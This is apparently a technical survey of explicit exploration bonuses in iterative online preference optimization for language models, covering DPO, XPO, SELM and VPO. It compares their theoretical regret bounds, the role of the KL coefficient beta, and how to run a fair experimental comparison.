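# How much explicit exploration adds to iterative online preference optimization

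## Plain online preference optimization and what explicit exploration adds

Online preference optimization fine-tunes a language model on judgements about its own output. The model writes two or more responses to a prompt, a person or another model judges which is better, and training makes the better one more likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. This is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn text predictors into assistants. In its plain forms, new responses turn up only by chance, because the model samples its text at random. Since 2024, several research groups have added a term or a rule that steers the model towards responses it has rarely tried, and have reported better models as a result. How much the addition improves on the plain cycle depends heavily on which methods are compared.

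### Preference labels and the objective

The raw material is the preference label: one judgement, by a person or a model, of which of two responses to a prompt is better. A label carries no information about how much better. To get from labels to a quantity that training can maximize, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the outcome of a comparison depend only on the difference between two rewards:

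$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, and a response that is one unit ahead wins about 73% of comparisons. Real preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore drops the scores and treats training as a game between two models, but much of the work on exploration keeps Bradley-Terry.

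Maximizing reward alone would let the model drift into regions where the reward estimate is simply wrong. The standard objective therefore sets a penalty against the reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning) and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a copy of the model from before preference training. The KL divergence measures how much their distributions over responses differ, and the KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this difference is penalized, so a small $\beta$ lets $\pi$ move far from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

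To optimize this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), developers first fit a separate reward model to the labels. The language model then generates responses, and PPO updates it by reinforcement learning to increase the reward model's score minus the KL penalty.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shorter route, which goes by the abbreviation DPO. The objective above has an exact solution:

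$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, far too many to add up in practice. But one can turn the equation round and solve for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a formula for the preference probability with no reward model in it, and maximum likelihood then yields the DPO loss:

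$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{\mathcal{D}} -\log \sigma\big(h_w - h_l\big), \qquad h_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

In each pair, $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the other, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of $|\mathcal{D}|$ labelled pairs. The quantity $h$ acts as an implicit reward, with $h_w$ for the preferred response and $h_l$ for the other. Training raises the probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$, giving the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. The loss averages only over labelled pairs, which matters for exploration because a response that appears in no pair contributes nothing to the loss. Its probability changes only as a side effect of training on other responses.

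### One round of iterative DPO

DPO in its original form is offline: the labelled pairs exist before training starts and stay fixed. Iterative DPO repeats the procedure on new pairs. One round goes like this:

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample two responses to each from the current model.
2. Pass each pair to the preference oracle, the reward or preference model that stands in for human judges, and record which response it prefers.
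3. Minimize the DPO loss on the new pairs, or on the new and old pairs together.
4. Start again at step 1 with the model that step 3 produced.

Implementations differ in how they collect preference pairs and whether they update the reference model. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collects fresh responses at every training step and uses a larger language model to label them. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), an open recipe that later exploration experiments reuse, works in a few large rounds, adds each round's pairs to all earlier ones and can begin from an existing preference dataset. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) runs three rounds on that pipeline and keeps the reference model fixed. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also runs three rounds, but replaces the reference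 model with the newest model each time. It ranks one fresh response against two stored ones and keeps the best and the worst, so some of its "online" pairs may contain no fresh response.

Offline and online training are the ends of a scale. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the scale by the number of training updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Training is fully online when that number is one and offline when it is infinite.

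Plain methods explore passively, wherever they sit on this scale. They sample responses from a model trained towards high estimated reward while staying close to its reference model, and they never favour a response because labelling it would be informative. Nan and colleagues point out that the learner observes only what the current policy already tends to generate.

Suppose the starting model gives the best answer to a prompt once in 1,000 samples. A pair of samples then has a 0.2% chance of containing that answer. If the model's probabilities don't change, the chance is 0.6% over three rounds of two samples and 2.4% over three rounds of eight. It takes 693 samples to have an even chance of seeing the answer at least once. Suppose also that the answer's reward is one unit higher than that of every other answer. With $\beta = 1$, the exact solution of the objective gives this answer only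 about 0.3% of the time, so missing it matters little. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution gives it about 96% of the time. Reaching that solution requires a large shift towards an answer that the training data will almost certainly lack. Xie and colleagues prove that passive sampling can fail when $\beta$ is small.

This arithmetic treats the prompt in isolation, which is probably too pessimistic because a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Suppose there are 20,000 prompts, each with a best answer of the same rarity. One round of pairs will contain about 40 of those answers. If they have something in common, such as checking a calculation or asking what the user meant, training on them may make that behavior more frequent on all the other prompts, and the next round would then be more likely to include their best answers. Experiments are needed to tell whether training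 on real prompts carries over in this way.

### Where explicit exploration can enter

Explicit exploration means any bonus, novelty reward or selection rule meant to seek out uncertain or rarely tried responses. Most versions rest on optimism, which means treating uncertain options as if they were as good as the data allow. Xie and colleagues give the usual justification, which is that if the optimistic estimate is right, the model earns a high reward, and if it is wrong, the label reveals the mistake and improves the next estimate.

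Explicit exploration can be added through the training loss. Xie and colleagues add a single exploration bonus term to the DPO loss, and *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives a bonus from past comparisons and adds it to the training objective. Sampling and labelling can stay the same. The bonus works indirectly, by changing the model that generates the next round's responses.

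Exploration can also enter through the reward. In a PPO pipeline, this can be as simple as adding a reward for novel responses. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) describes a family of methods that alter the reward model itself, by fitting it to the labels while also favoring a large bonus term. The distinction between changing the reward and changing the loss is partly a matter of notation, because DPO expresses the reward through the policy, so the same substitution that produced the DPO loss turns a bonus on the reward into a term in the loss. Zhang and colleagues start from an optimistic reward model in this way and end with DPO plus one extra term. Such terms are appealing because they take little computation, whereas Li and colleagues note that explicit estimates of uncertainty, for instance from Bayesian models, generally take too much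 at the scale of language models.

Finally, exploration can enter through the choice of responses to label. A method can generate many candidates and label only the most informative, or it can sample from a different model, as Nan and colleagues do with an "explorer" policy that supplies one response in each pair. Some pipelines include a mild form of selection without emphasizing it. *RLHF Workflow* trains on the best and worst of eight responses per prompt, which Xie and colleagues class as a heuristic exploration strategy. This gives better training pairs, but the oracle has to judge all eight responses to produce each one. A label budget, the number of preference labels a method may use, has to include all of these judgements and be kept separate from the number of responses the model generates.

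In the example of the rare best answer, a bonus that raised its probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50 would put it in about 4% of pairs. At the original probability, a set of 100 candidates would include it about 10% of the time, but the selection rule would still have to pick it. Neither method distinguishes good rare responses from bad ones in advance. Presumably most rare responses are rare because they are poor, and each label used on one of them leaves one fewer for comparing two plausible answers. Only an experiment can show whether the benefit of exploration outweighs this loss.

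### The comparison that isolates exploration

Most such experiments report results on chat benchmarks. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge model compares a system's responses with those of a November 2023 preview of GPT-4. Its length-controlled (LC) win rate adjusts the share of wins for response length. Arena-Hard applies a similar procedure to harder prompts from live user conversations. In MT-Bench, a judge model scores two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. Zhang and colleagues describe MT-Bench as the noisier measure.

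Papers often lead with the improvement over the starting model, but that number is nearly useless for judging exploration. It combines the gains from preference labels, fresh responses and exploration, and would look impressive even if exploration contributed nothing. Zhang and colleagues report that their method, which uses an exploration bonus, raised the LC win rate of Zephyr-7B-SFT, a small open model, by 16.24 points, from 8.01% to 24.25%. Their plain iterative DPO, without the bonus, raised it by 14.18 points, about 87% as much. Only the 2.06-point difference between the two bears on the bonus. More than half of the plain method's gain came from a single pass of ordinary DPO before the online rounds began, which took the model to 15.41%.

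Separating these contributions takes three arms:

- an offline arm, which trains on pairs that exist before training starts;
- a plain online arm, which trains on fresh responses from the current model, with passive exploration only;
- an exploring arm, which is the plain online arm plus the bonus, novelty reward or selection rule.

The offline, plain online and exploring arms all start from the same model and use the same prompts, preference oracle, number of labels and tuning effort. The difference between the offline and plain online arms measures how much fresh responses add, and the difference between the plain online and exploring arms measures how much explicit exploration adds.

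Each condition that the online and offline arms share is ruled out as an explanation for the difference between them. The oracle is one such condition, but Guo and colleagues did not hold it fixed. Human raters in their summarization experiment preferred online DPO to offline DPO in 64% of comparisons and the reverse in 8%, but the offline arm learned from human labels and the online arm from a large language model's labels. The result therefore mixes the effect of fresh responses with that of a change of labeller. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same reward model to rank responses in both arms. From a starting LC win rate of 27.3%, offline DPO reached 53.2% and online DPO 83.1%, with no exploration bonus in either arm. This 30-point gap is much larger than the two points in the Zephyr comparison, but the experiments differ in model, data and oracle, so their figures can't be combined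 into a single breakdown of the gains.

Any addition looks good against a poorly tuned baseline. Zhang and colleagues searched over batch size, learning rate and number of rounds to find the best settings for plain iterative DPO, then ran their own method with those settings. This comparison is fair, and perhaps generous to the baseline, although their method has one hyperparameter that plain DPO lacks, the weight of the exploration bonus.

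The arms should also differ only in exploration. In the theoretical version of their algorithm, Xie and colleagues draw one response of each pair from the reference model, whereas ordinary online DPO draws both from the current model. Setting the bonus to zero in that version therefore gives an algorithm close to online DPO but not identical to it. Their experiment builds on an ordinary iterative pipeline, and its baseline is the same setup with a bonus weight of zero. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) likewise runs plain online DPO and the bonus of Xie and colleagues with the same $\beta$, the same three rounds and the same labeller. It also mixes half of a fixed preference dataset into every round, so exploration can influence less of the training data.

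Comparing two perfectly matched arms can still mislead if each arm is a single training run. Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can shift the win rate by 3 to 4 points on both AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. That is more than the 2.06-point difference between the exploring and plain arms on Zephyr, where the scores are averages over three runs. Distinguishing an effect this small from random variation requires several complete training runs per arm.

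## When theory says passive sampling fails, and when it says it suffices

Whether a two-point gain justifies several more training runs depends partly on how much exploration should help. Two theoretical results seem to conflict on this. Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO, which explores only passively, can need exponentially many comparisons to find a better response. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that a learner with no exploration bonus can improve at the same rate over time as optimistic methods. Both results hold, and the KL coefficient $\beta$ explains most of the difference.

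### A two-response problem that traps online DPO

Proposition 2.1 of Xie and colleagues shows that passive sampling can fail even on a problem with one prompt and two possible responses. For any $\beta$ below $\frac{1}{8}\log 2$ (about 0.087), there is a reference model for which, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first $\frac{1}{2}\exp\left(\frac{1}{8\beta}\right)$ rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the best achievable objective (reward minus KL penalty). A round here means one labelled pair, whereas a practical pipeline uses a large batch per round.

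In the proof, the good response has reward 1 and the ordinary response has reward 1/2. The reference model writes the good response with probability $p = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{8\beta}\right)$. The learner has only two policies to choose from, the reference model and the optimal policy, and it starts from the reference model. Training then gets stuck as follows:

1. Both sampled responses are the ordinary one with probability $(1-p)^2$, which is close to 1 when $p$ is small.
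2. A pair of identical responses carries no information. The implicit rewards $h_w$ and $h_l$ are equal under any policy, so both policies have the same DPO loss.
3. The proof breaks the tie in favor of the reference model, and the next round starts exactly where this one did.

After $\frac{1}{2p}$ rounds, the learner still has a roughly 37% chance of never having sampled the good response. Always giving that response would raise the expected reward by at least 1/4, with a KL penalty of $\beta \log \frac{1}{p}$, which equals 1/8 whatever $\beta$ is. Subtracting the penalty from the gain gives the shortfall of at least 1/8. With a smaller $\beta$, the good response can be much rarer and still be worth switching to.

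At $\beta = 0.05$, the reference model generates the good response 8% of the time and, by the proposition, online DPO can fail for about 6 rounds, which is no obstacle in practice. At $\beta = 0.02$, it can fail for about 259 rounds. At $\beta = 0.01$, the good response appears once in 268,000 samples and online DPO can fail for about 134,000 rounds.

A learner that broke the tie in step 3 in favor of the untried response would escape immediately, and this is roughly what an exploration bonus is for. But the example is an easy case for bonuses, because there is only one untried response to favor.

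### Comparing beta with values used in practice

A value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the rewards, because the optimal policy depends on $r/\beta$ and doubling both leaves it unchanged. But the Bradley-Terry model fixes the scale by tying reward differences to win probabilities. The reward gap of 1/2 in the proposition means the good response beats the ordinary one only 62% of the time, a rather weak preference.

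The same proof works for any reward gap $\Delta$ if the good response has probability $\exp\left(-\frac{\Delta}{4\beta}\right)$ under the reference model. Online DPO can then remain at least $\Delta/4$ short for $\frac{1}{2}\exp\left(\frac{\Delta}{4\beta}\right)$ rounds. Xie and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 in their own experiment, above the proposition's limit of 0.087. At this value, the extended formula gives fewer than two rounds if the good response wins 62% of comparisons, about 8 if it wins 75%, about 790 at 95%, and about 49,000 at 99%. Whether $\beta = 0.1$ is small or large therefore depends on how decisive the labels are. If a preference oracle always labels the higher-scoring response the winner, no finite Bradley-Terry gap describes its labels, so the formula doesn't apply.

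"Response" also has to be read loosely. The relevant probability is that of producing any response of a certain kind, such as a correct proof or a useful clarifying question. Any particular 200-word text is extremely improbable, but the model doesn't need to produce that exact text.

### What an exploration bonus can guarantee

Xie and colleagues prove a positive result for their own algorithm, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), which adds a bonus to the DPO loss. After $T$ comparisons, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its best policy $\hat{\pi}$ satisfies

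$$J_\beta(\pi^*) - J_\beta(\hat{\pi}) \;\lesssim\; (V_{\max} + R_{\max})\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)\, \log(|\Pi| T/\delta)\, \log^2 T}{T}}$$

Here $J_\beta$ is the KL-penalized objective, $\Pi$ is the set of policies the model can represent, $R_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of comparisons proportional to $C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithms and the reward terms, with no explicit factor of $\exp(1/\beta)$.

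The coefficient $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ measures coverability, which is how well a single sampling distribution could serve every policy in the set:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi) = \min_{\mu}\, \max_{\pi \in \Pi,\, y}\, \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

Coverability is the largest factor by which any policy favors a response more than the sampling distribution $\mu$ does, when $\mu$ is chosen to make that factor as small as possible. With two responses, sampling each with equal probability keeps the factor at 2 or below, however small the reference model's probability $p$ of the good response. If $\mu$ is the reference model, the factor can approach $1/p$, or 268,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. XPO's guarantee depends on coverability, which is at most 2 here, whereas passive sampling has to wait for the reference model to produce the good response.

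Coverability can be large. For one prompt, it is the sum, over responses, of the highest probability that any policy in the set gives each response. If 10,000 policies each give probability 1 to a different response, the sum is 10,000, and a learner with no other information has to try thousands of candidates with or without a bonus. Xie and colleagues give a general upper bound of about $\exp(V_{\max}/\beta)$ and expect the true value to be far lower when policies are random or similar to one another. If that is wrong for real language models, $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ reintroduces the exponential dependence.

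The theorem also assumes that labels follow Bradley-Terry, that $\Pi$ contains the optimal policy (realizability), and that no policy in $\Pi$ changes the log-probability of a response by more than $V_{\max}/\beta$ relative to the reference model. The algorithm must also minimize its loss exactly, but the bonus makes the loss non-convex, and the authors expect this minimization to become harder as $\beta$ shrinks. They warn that drawing both responses from the current model, as their experiment does, can stop exploration when $\beta$ is small.

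The bound on the number of comparisons also grows exponentially with the reward range. The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ in the error becomes $e^{4R_{\max}}$ in the number of comparisons, which is about 55 for a range of 1 and 163,000 for a range of 3. Xie and colleagues regard this dependence as intrinsic to Bradley-Terry and note that earlier guarantees have it too. The size of a large gap is hard to estimate from labels, since a response 5 units ahead wins 99.3% of the time and one 6 units ahead wins 99.8%.

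Given these constants, the two theorems together don't establish that XPO beats online DPO at $\beta = 0.05$, though XPO may do much better than its bound. In the two-response problem, that bound guarantees an error below 1/8 only after about 13,000 comparisons, even with the hidden constant set to one and the logarithms dropped. Online DPO is proven to fail for longer than that only when $\beta$ is below about 0.012.

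Not every bonus has such a guarantee. Xie and colleagues point out that the guarantee for a concurrent method, value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), grows exponentially with the KL parameter, and that Zhang and colleagues give no sample-complexity guarantee for their bonus.

### Why greedy sampling can be enough

Wu and colleagues analyze a learner without a bonus. In each round it samples one response from its current policy and one from the reference model. It then fits a reward function to all the labels so far and uses the policy that is optimal for that estimate. They call this greedy sampling because it treats the estimate as correct, although the policy still samples at random.

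Their measure is regret, the sum over all $T$ rounds of how far each round's policy falls short of the optimum. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = O\big(e^{1/\beta}\; d\; \log(N T/\delta)\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The eluder dimension $d$ is roughly a count of how often a new comparison can still surprise a learner whose estimate fits all the earlier ones. If $d$ stays roughly constant, regret grows only with $\log T$. In ordinary bandit problems, which have no KL penalty, it must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$ in the worst case. After a million rounds, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000 and $\log T$ is about 14. Wu and colleagues obtain the same order for general preferences, including circular ones.

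The KL penalty makes this possible. With rewards between 0 and 1, the exact solution of the penalized objective can make no response more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference model does. The reference model therefore already generates, at least occasionally, any response the optimal policy would generate often. At $\beta = 1$, it generates each such response at least 37% as often as the optimal policy does. At $\beta = 0.1$, that minimum falls to about 1/22,000.

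The bound therefore contains the same kind of exponential that passive sampling can require under Proposition 2.1, so the two results are compatible. This learner can also get stuck on the two-response problem. While its current policy equals the reference model, taking one response from each is the same as taking both from the reference model. If the fitting step breaks ties as before, regret can reach $\frac{1}{16}\exp\left(\frac{1}{8\beta}\right)$ before the good response appears. A better proof might reduce the exponent, but it couldn't remove the exponential for every problem.

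Optimistic methods avoid the exponential factor because they need accurate estimates for the same kind of responses they collect as data. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a bonus large enough that the estimated reward is never too low, so the shortfall in each round depends on errors for responses drawn from the current policy. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, show that a greedy learner's shortfall depends instead on errors under a policy somewhere between the current one and the optimum. The learner never samples from this intermediate policy, so the proof has to convert one distribution into the other, which introduces an exponential factor.

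For learners that observe rewards directly, Wang and colleagues remove the eluder dimension from the greedy bound, leaving a factor of $\frac{1}{\beta}e^{2/\beta}$. They also extend the approach to preference labels. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives the earlier optimistic bound as proportional to $d/\beta$, again ignoring logarithms. The table compares how these factors depend on $\beta$.

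| $\beta$ | Rounds for which online DPO can fail (reward gap 1/2) | Greedy bound, to be multiplied by $d$ | Greedy bound without $d$ | Optimistic bound, to be multiplied by $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not covered | 2.7 | 7.4 | 1 |
| 0.1 | not covered | 22,000 | 4.9 billion | 10 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 490 million | 4.7 × 10¹⁸ | 20 |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 7.2 × 10⁸⁸ | 100 |

At $\beta = 1$, the greedy bound that doesn't depend on $d$ is smaller than the optimistic one once $d$ exceeds about 7. At $\beta = 0.1$, $d$ would have to exceed about 490 million. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude, in general terms, that greedy sampling has the sharper bound under strong regularization and that explicit exploration has the sharper bound as regularization weakens. But these are upper bounds on regret, so a large one doesn't mean that greedy sampling performs badly. At $\beta = 0.05$, greedy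 sampling is proven to fail for 6 rounds, while the factor in its upper bound is 490 million, so its actual performance could fall almost anywhere between what these two results imply.

The simulations by Wu and colleagues don't narrow this range. They compared greedy sampling with two strengths of optimistic bonus on small linear problems with six possible actions. Convergence was similar, and greedy sampling had slightly higher regret. But they set $\beta$ to 1, more than eleven times the limit in Proposition 2.1, and at that value neither theory predicts a serious problem for greedy sampling.

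The fast rates also apply only to the KL-penalized objective. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* notes that results for unpenalized reward still have the slower rate, with samples growing as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Chat benchmarks don't subtract a KL penalty from a model's win rate. Xie and colleagues can turn their theorem into a bound on unpenalized reward by letting $\beta$ shrink as $T$ grows. An explicit factor of $\exp(1/\beta)$ in the theorem's bound would rule this out.

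### When the reference model already covers good responses

How rare good responses are matters as well as $\beta$. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, study a two-stage method with no explicit exploration. It samples from the reference model, fits a reward function, samples again from the resulting policy and refits. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, it needs a number of samples of order

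$$\max\left(\frac{D^2}{\beta^2},\; \frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}\right) \log N$$

The coefficient $D^2$ measures the reference model's coverage, and it is larger when coverage is poorer. It is the largest possible ratio of two candidate reward functions' squared disagreement on one response to their average squared disagreement on the reference model's responses. The number of samples required grows with the sum of an accuracy term and a coverage term, not their product. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a target error of 0.001, the accuracy term is 10,000 and the coverage term is $100D^2$, so the coverage term is the smaller of the two until $D^2$ exceeds 100. In the two-response problem, if only the good response's reward is unknown, $D^2$ equals $1/p$, which is 268,000 at $\beta = 0.01$.

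Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}\log N$ for small errors that applies to every algorithm, including those that explore. So with good coverage, the passive method matches the best possible order in the worst case. A bonus could still save a constant factor, which might be visible in an experiment with three rounds.

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) make a related objection, that Proposition 2.1 describes the wait for a first good sample but not how quickly the error falls once DPO is working. They analyze plain online DPO, with no exploration bonus, for linear softmax policies, in which fixed features of each response determine its probability. If the first batch is large enough, the update moves the model closer to the optimum, where its samples are more informative,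 and each later batch improves on the last. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ then takes on the order of $C \log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels in total, where $C$ measures coverage over the relevant range of policies. Any method that learns only from the starting model's samples needs at least order $C/\varepsilon^2$. For an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, online DPO needs about $4.6C$ labels, compared with $10{,}000C$ for those methods.

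However, the size of the first batch must exceed a threshold of order $C$. The simplest upper bound on $C$ is $e^{2R}$, where $R$ bounds the distance between the optimal policy's parameters and the reference model's. For fixed rewards this distance is proportional to $1/\beta$, so an exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ can reappear. Kim and colleagues say that $C$ may be much smaller, possibly only polynomial in $R$. They also propose a sampler that uses response features to select informative responses before training begins, and prove that it converges in two rounds without depending on $C$. This method uses a small amount of explicit exploration at the start and ordinary sampling afterwards.

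### Where a bonus should help

The results imply a testable prediction that bonuses should help most when good responses are rare under the reference model and $\beta$ is small relative to the reward gap $\Delta$. The optimal policy usually chooses a response with reference probability $p$ only if $p$ is above roughly $e^{-\Delta/\beta}$. Passive sampling is likely to miss that response only if $p$ is well below one over the number of samples. A bonus can therefore help when $p$ lies between these limits.

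Suppose one kind of response beats the usual one 95% of the time, and a run samples 120,000 responses in total (three rounds of two responses to each of 20,000 prompts). Suppose also, in passive sampling's favor, that finding such a response on one prompt helps on all the others. At $\beta = 0.1$, a bonus could then help when $p$ is between about $10^{-13}$ and $10^{-5}$. If nothing carries over between prompts, each prompt has only six samples and the upper limit rises to about 10%. At $\beta = 1$, $p$ would have to be above 5%, so even without carryover a bonus could help only when $p$ is between 5% and about 10%.

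Coverability adds the condition that there must be few enough plausible alternatives for the bonus to try. Hard mathematics problems are a more demanding test than ordinary chat prompts because a model seldom samples a correct solution to them. If a bonus helped just as much at a large $\beta$, or on prompts where the reference model already often writes good responses, the gain would probably not come from discovering rare responses.

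## Bonuses that push the model away from its reference: SELM, XPO and VPO

Three groups published almost the same exploration bonus in the same week of May 2024. Zhang and colleagues named theirs Self-Exploring Language Models (SELM), Xie and colleagues XPO, and Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, VPO. Each method adds one term to the DPO loss that makes certain responses less likely, typically those of the reference model, and so leaves more probability for responses the model has rarely tried. In their developers' own experiments, SELM and XPO beat plain iterative DPO by 1.5 to 2.1 points in LC win rate. Li and colleagues later reran these bonuses.

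### From an optimistic reward to one extra term

Several reward functions usually fit a set of preference labels equally well, because nobody has compared the responses on which those functions disagree. Plain training picks one regardless of what it implies about untried responses. An optimistic learner is biased toward a function under which the best achievable result is high.

Cen and colleagues write this as one minimization over reward functions:

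$$\min_r \left\{ \sum_{\mathcal{D}} -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) \;-\; \alpha \max_\pi J(r,\pi) \right\}$$

Here $J(r,\pi)$ is the KL-penalized objective under reward $r$, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus. The problem as stated has no solution. Bradley-Terry depends only on reward differences, so adding 100 to the reward of every response leaves the fit unchanged and raises the best achievable value by 100. Cen and colleagues prevent this by requiring the reward to average zero over the responses of a fixed "calibration policy" $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$. Zhang and colleagues get the same effect by subtracting the reward of a response drawn from the reference model.

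The inner maximization has the exact solution that DPO already uses, and the rest follows in a few steps:

1. For a given reward $r$, the optimal policy $\pi_r$ makes $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ equal to $\beta \log Z(x)$ for every response to the prompt.
2. The best achievable value is the average of that expression over the responses of $\pi_r$, so it also equals $\beta \log Z(x)$.
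3. Since the expression is the same for every response, averaging it over the responses of $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$ gives the same value. Their rewards average zero by definition, which leaves only the log ratio.
4. Writing the reward in terms of the policy, as in DPO, turns the whole problem into a loss on the language model.

The result, after dropping a constant, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \sum_{\mathcal{D}} -\log \sigma(h_w - h_l) \;+\; \alpha\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

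Minimizing the second term lowers the log-likelihood of the calibration policy's responses. This encourages optimism because these responses have average reward zero by definition, so if a policy is optimal for its reward function but rarely generates them, that reward function must assign higher rewards to other responses.

Xie and colleagues arrive at nearly the same term from an identity that holds for any policy $\pi$ and any distribution $\nu$ over responses:

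$$J_\beta(\pi^*) - J_\beta(\pi) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[\log \pi - \log \pi^*\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e_\pi] - \mathbb{E}_{\nu}[e_\pi], \qquad e_\pi = \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} - r$$

The quantity $e_\pi$ is the error of the policy's implicit reward. Fitting the labels makes this error similar across responses, so the last two terms cancel. The bonus reduces the first term by making responses drawn from $\nu$ less likely.

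The two-response problem where online DPO gets stuck shows why both parts matter. The learner stays at the reference model, whose implicit reward is zero for every response. If $\nu$ is also the reference model, the last two terms cancel exactly, and the first term accounts for the whole shortfall (0.33 at $\beta = 0.05$). DPO can't reduce it, because a pair of identical responses fits either policy equally well. But the ordinary response has a log-probability of $-0.09$ under the reference model and $-7.6$ under the optimal policy, so even a tiny bonus breaks the tie in favor of the optimal policy.

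### How the three methods differ

SELM uses the reference model as its calibration policy, which gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SELM}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \alpha\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

XPO's loss absorbs $\beta$ into the weight and uses sampled responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{XPO}} = \sum_{\mathcal{D}} -\log \sigma(h_w - h_l) + \alpha \sum_{i} \log \pi(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i)$$

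In the main version of the algorithm, $\tilde{y}_i$ is the response in pair $i$ that came from the reference model. VPO uses the general form derived above, which allows any fixed calibration policy, and samples both responses in each pair from the current model.

The choice of calibration policy affects VPO's guarantee. For rewards that are linear in $d$ known features, Cen and colleagues show that the regret after $T$ rounds is at most of order $\exp(2C + C/\beta)\sqrt{\kappa d T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $C$ limits the size of the reward parameters, and $\kappa$ is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the calibration policy to its probability under the reference model. Calibrating on the reference model itself gives $\kappa = 1$. With $C = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential factor is about 163,000, so the bound, like the greedy bounds, is weak at small $\beta$.

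Cen and colleagues also reverse the term's sign for offline training, where no new labels will correct an overestimate. The reversed term rewards the model for keeping the calibration policy's responses likely. When the calibration policy is the reference model, this amounts to an additional KL penalty. The optimistic and pessimistic versions differ only in whether the term pushes the model away from the calibration policy or towards it.

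The experiments depart from these formulas in what the bonus acts on:

| Version | Preference pairs | Responses made less likely | Reference model | Bonus weight $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELM, experiment | Best and worst of one fresh and two stored responses | The fresh response | Newest model | 0.001 on Zephyr, 0.0001 on Llama-3 |
| XPO, theory | One from the current model, one from the reference | The reference model's response | Starting model | Proportional to $\beta$, smaller for longer runs |
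| XPO, experiment | Two from the current model | The responses in the pairs | Starting model | 0.00001, then 0.000005, then 0 |
| VPO, theory | Two from the current model | Those of a fixed calibration policy | Starting model | Shrinks exponentially in $1/\beta$ |

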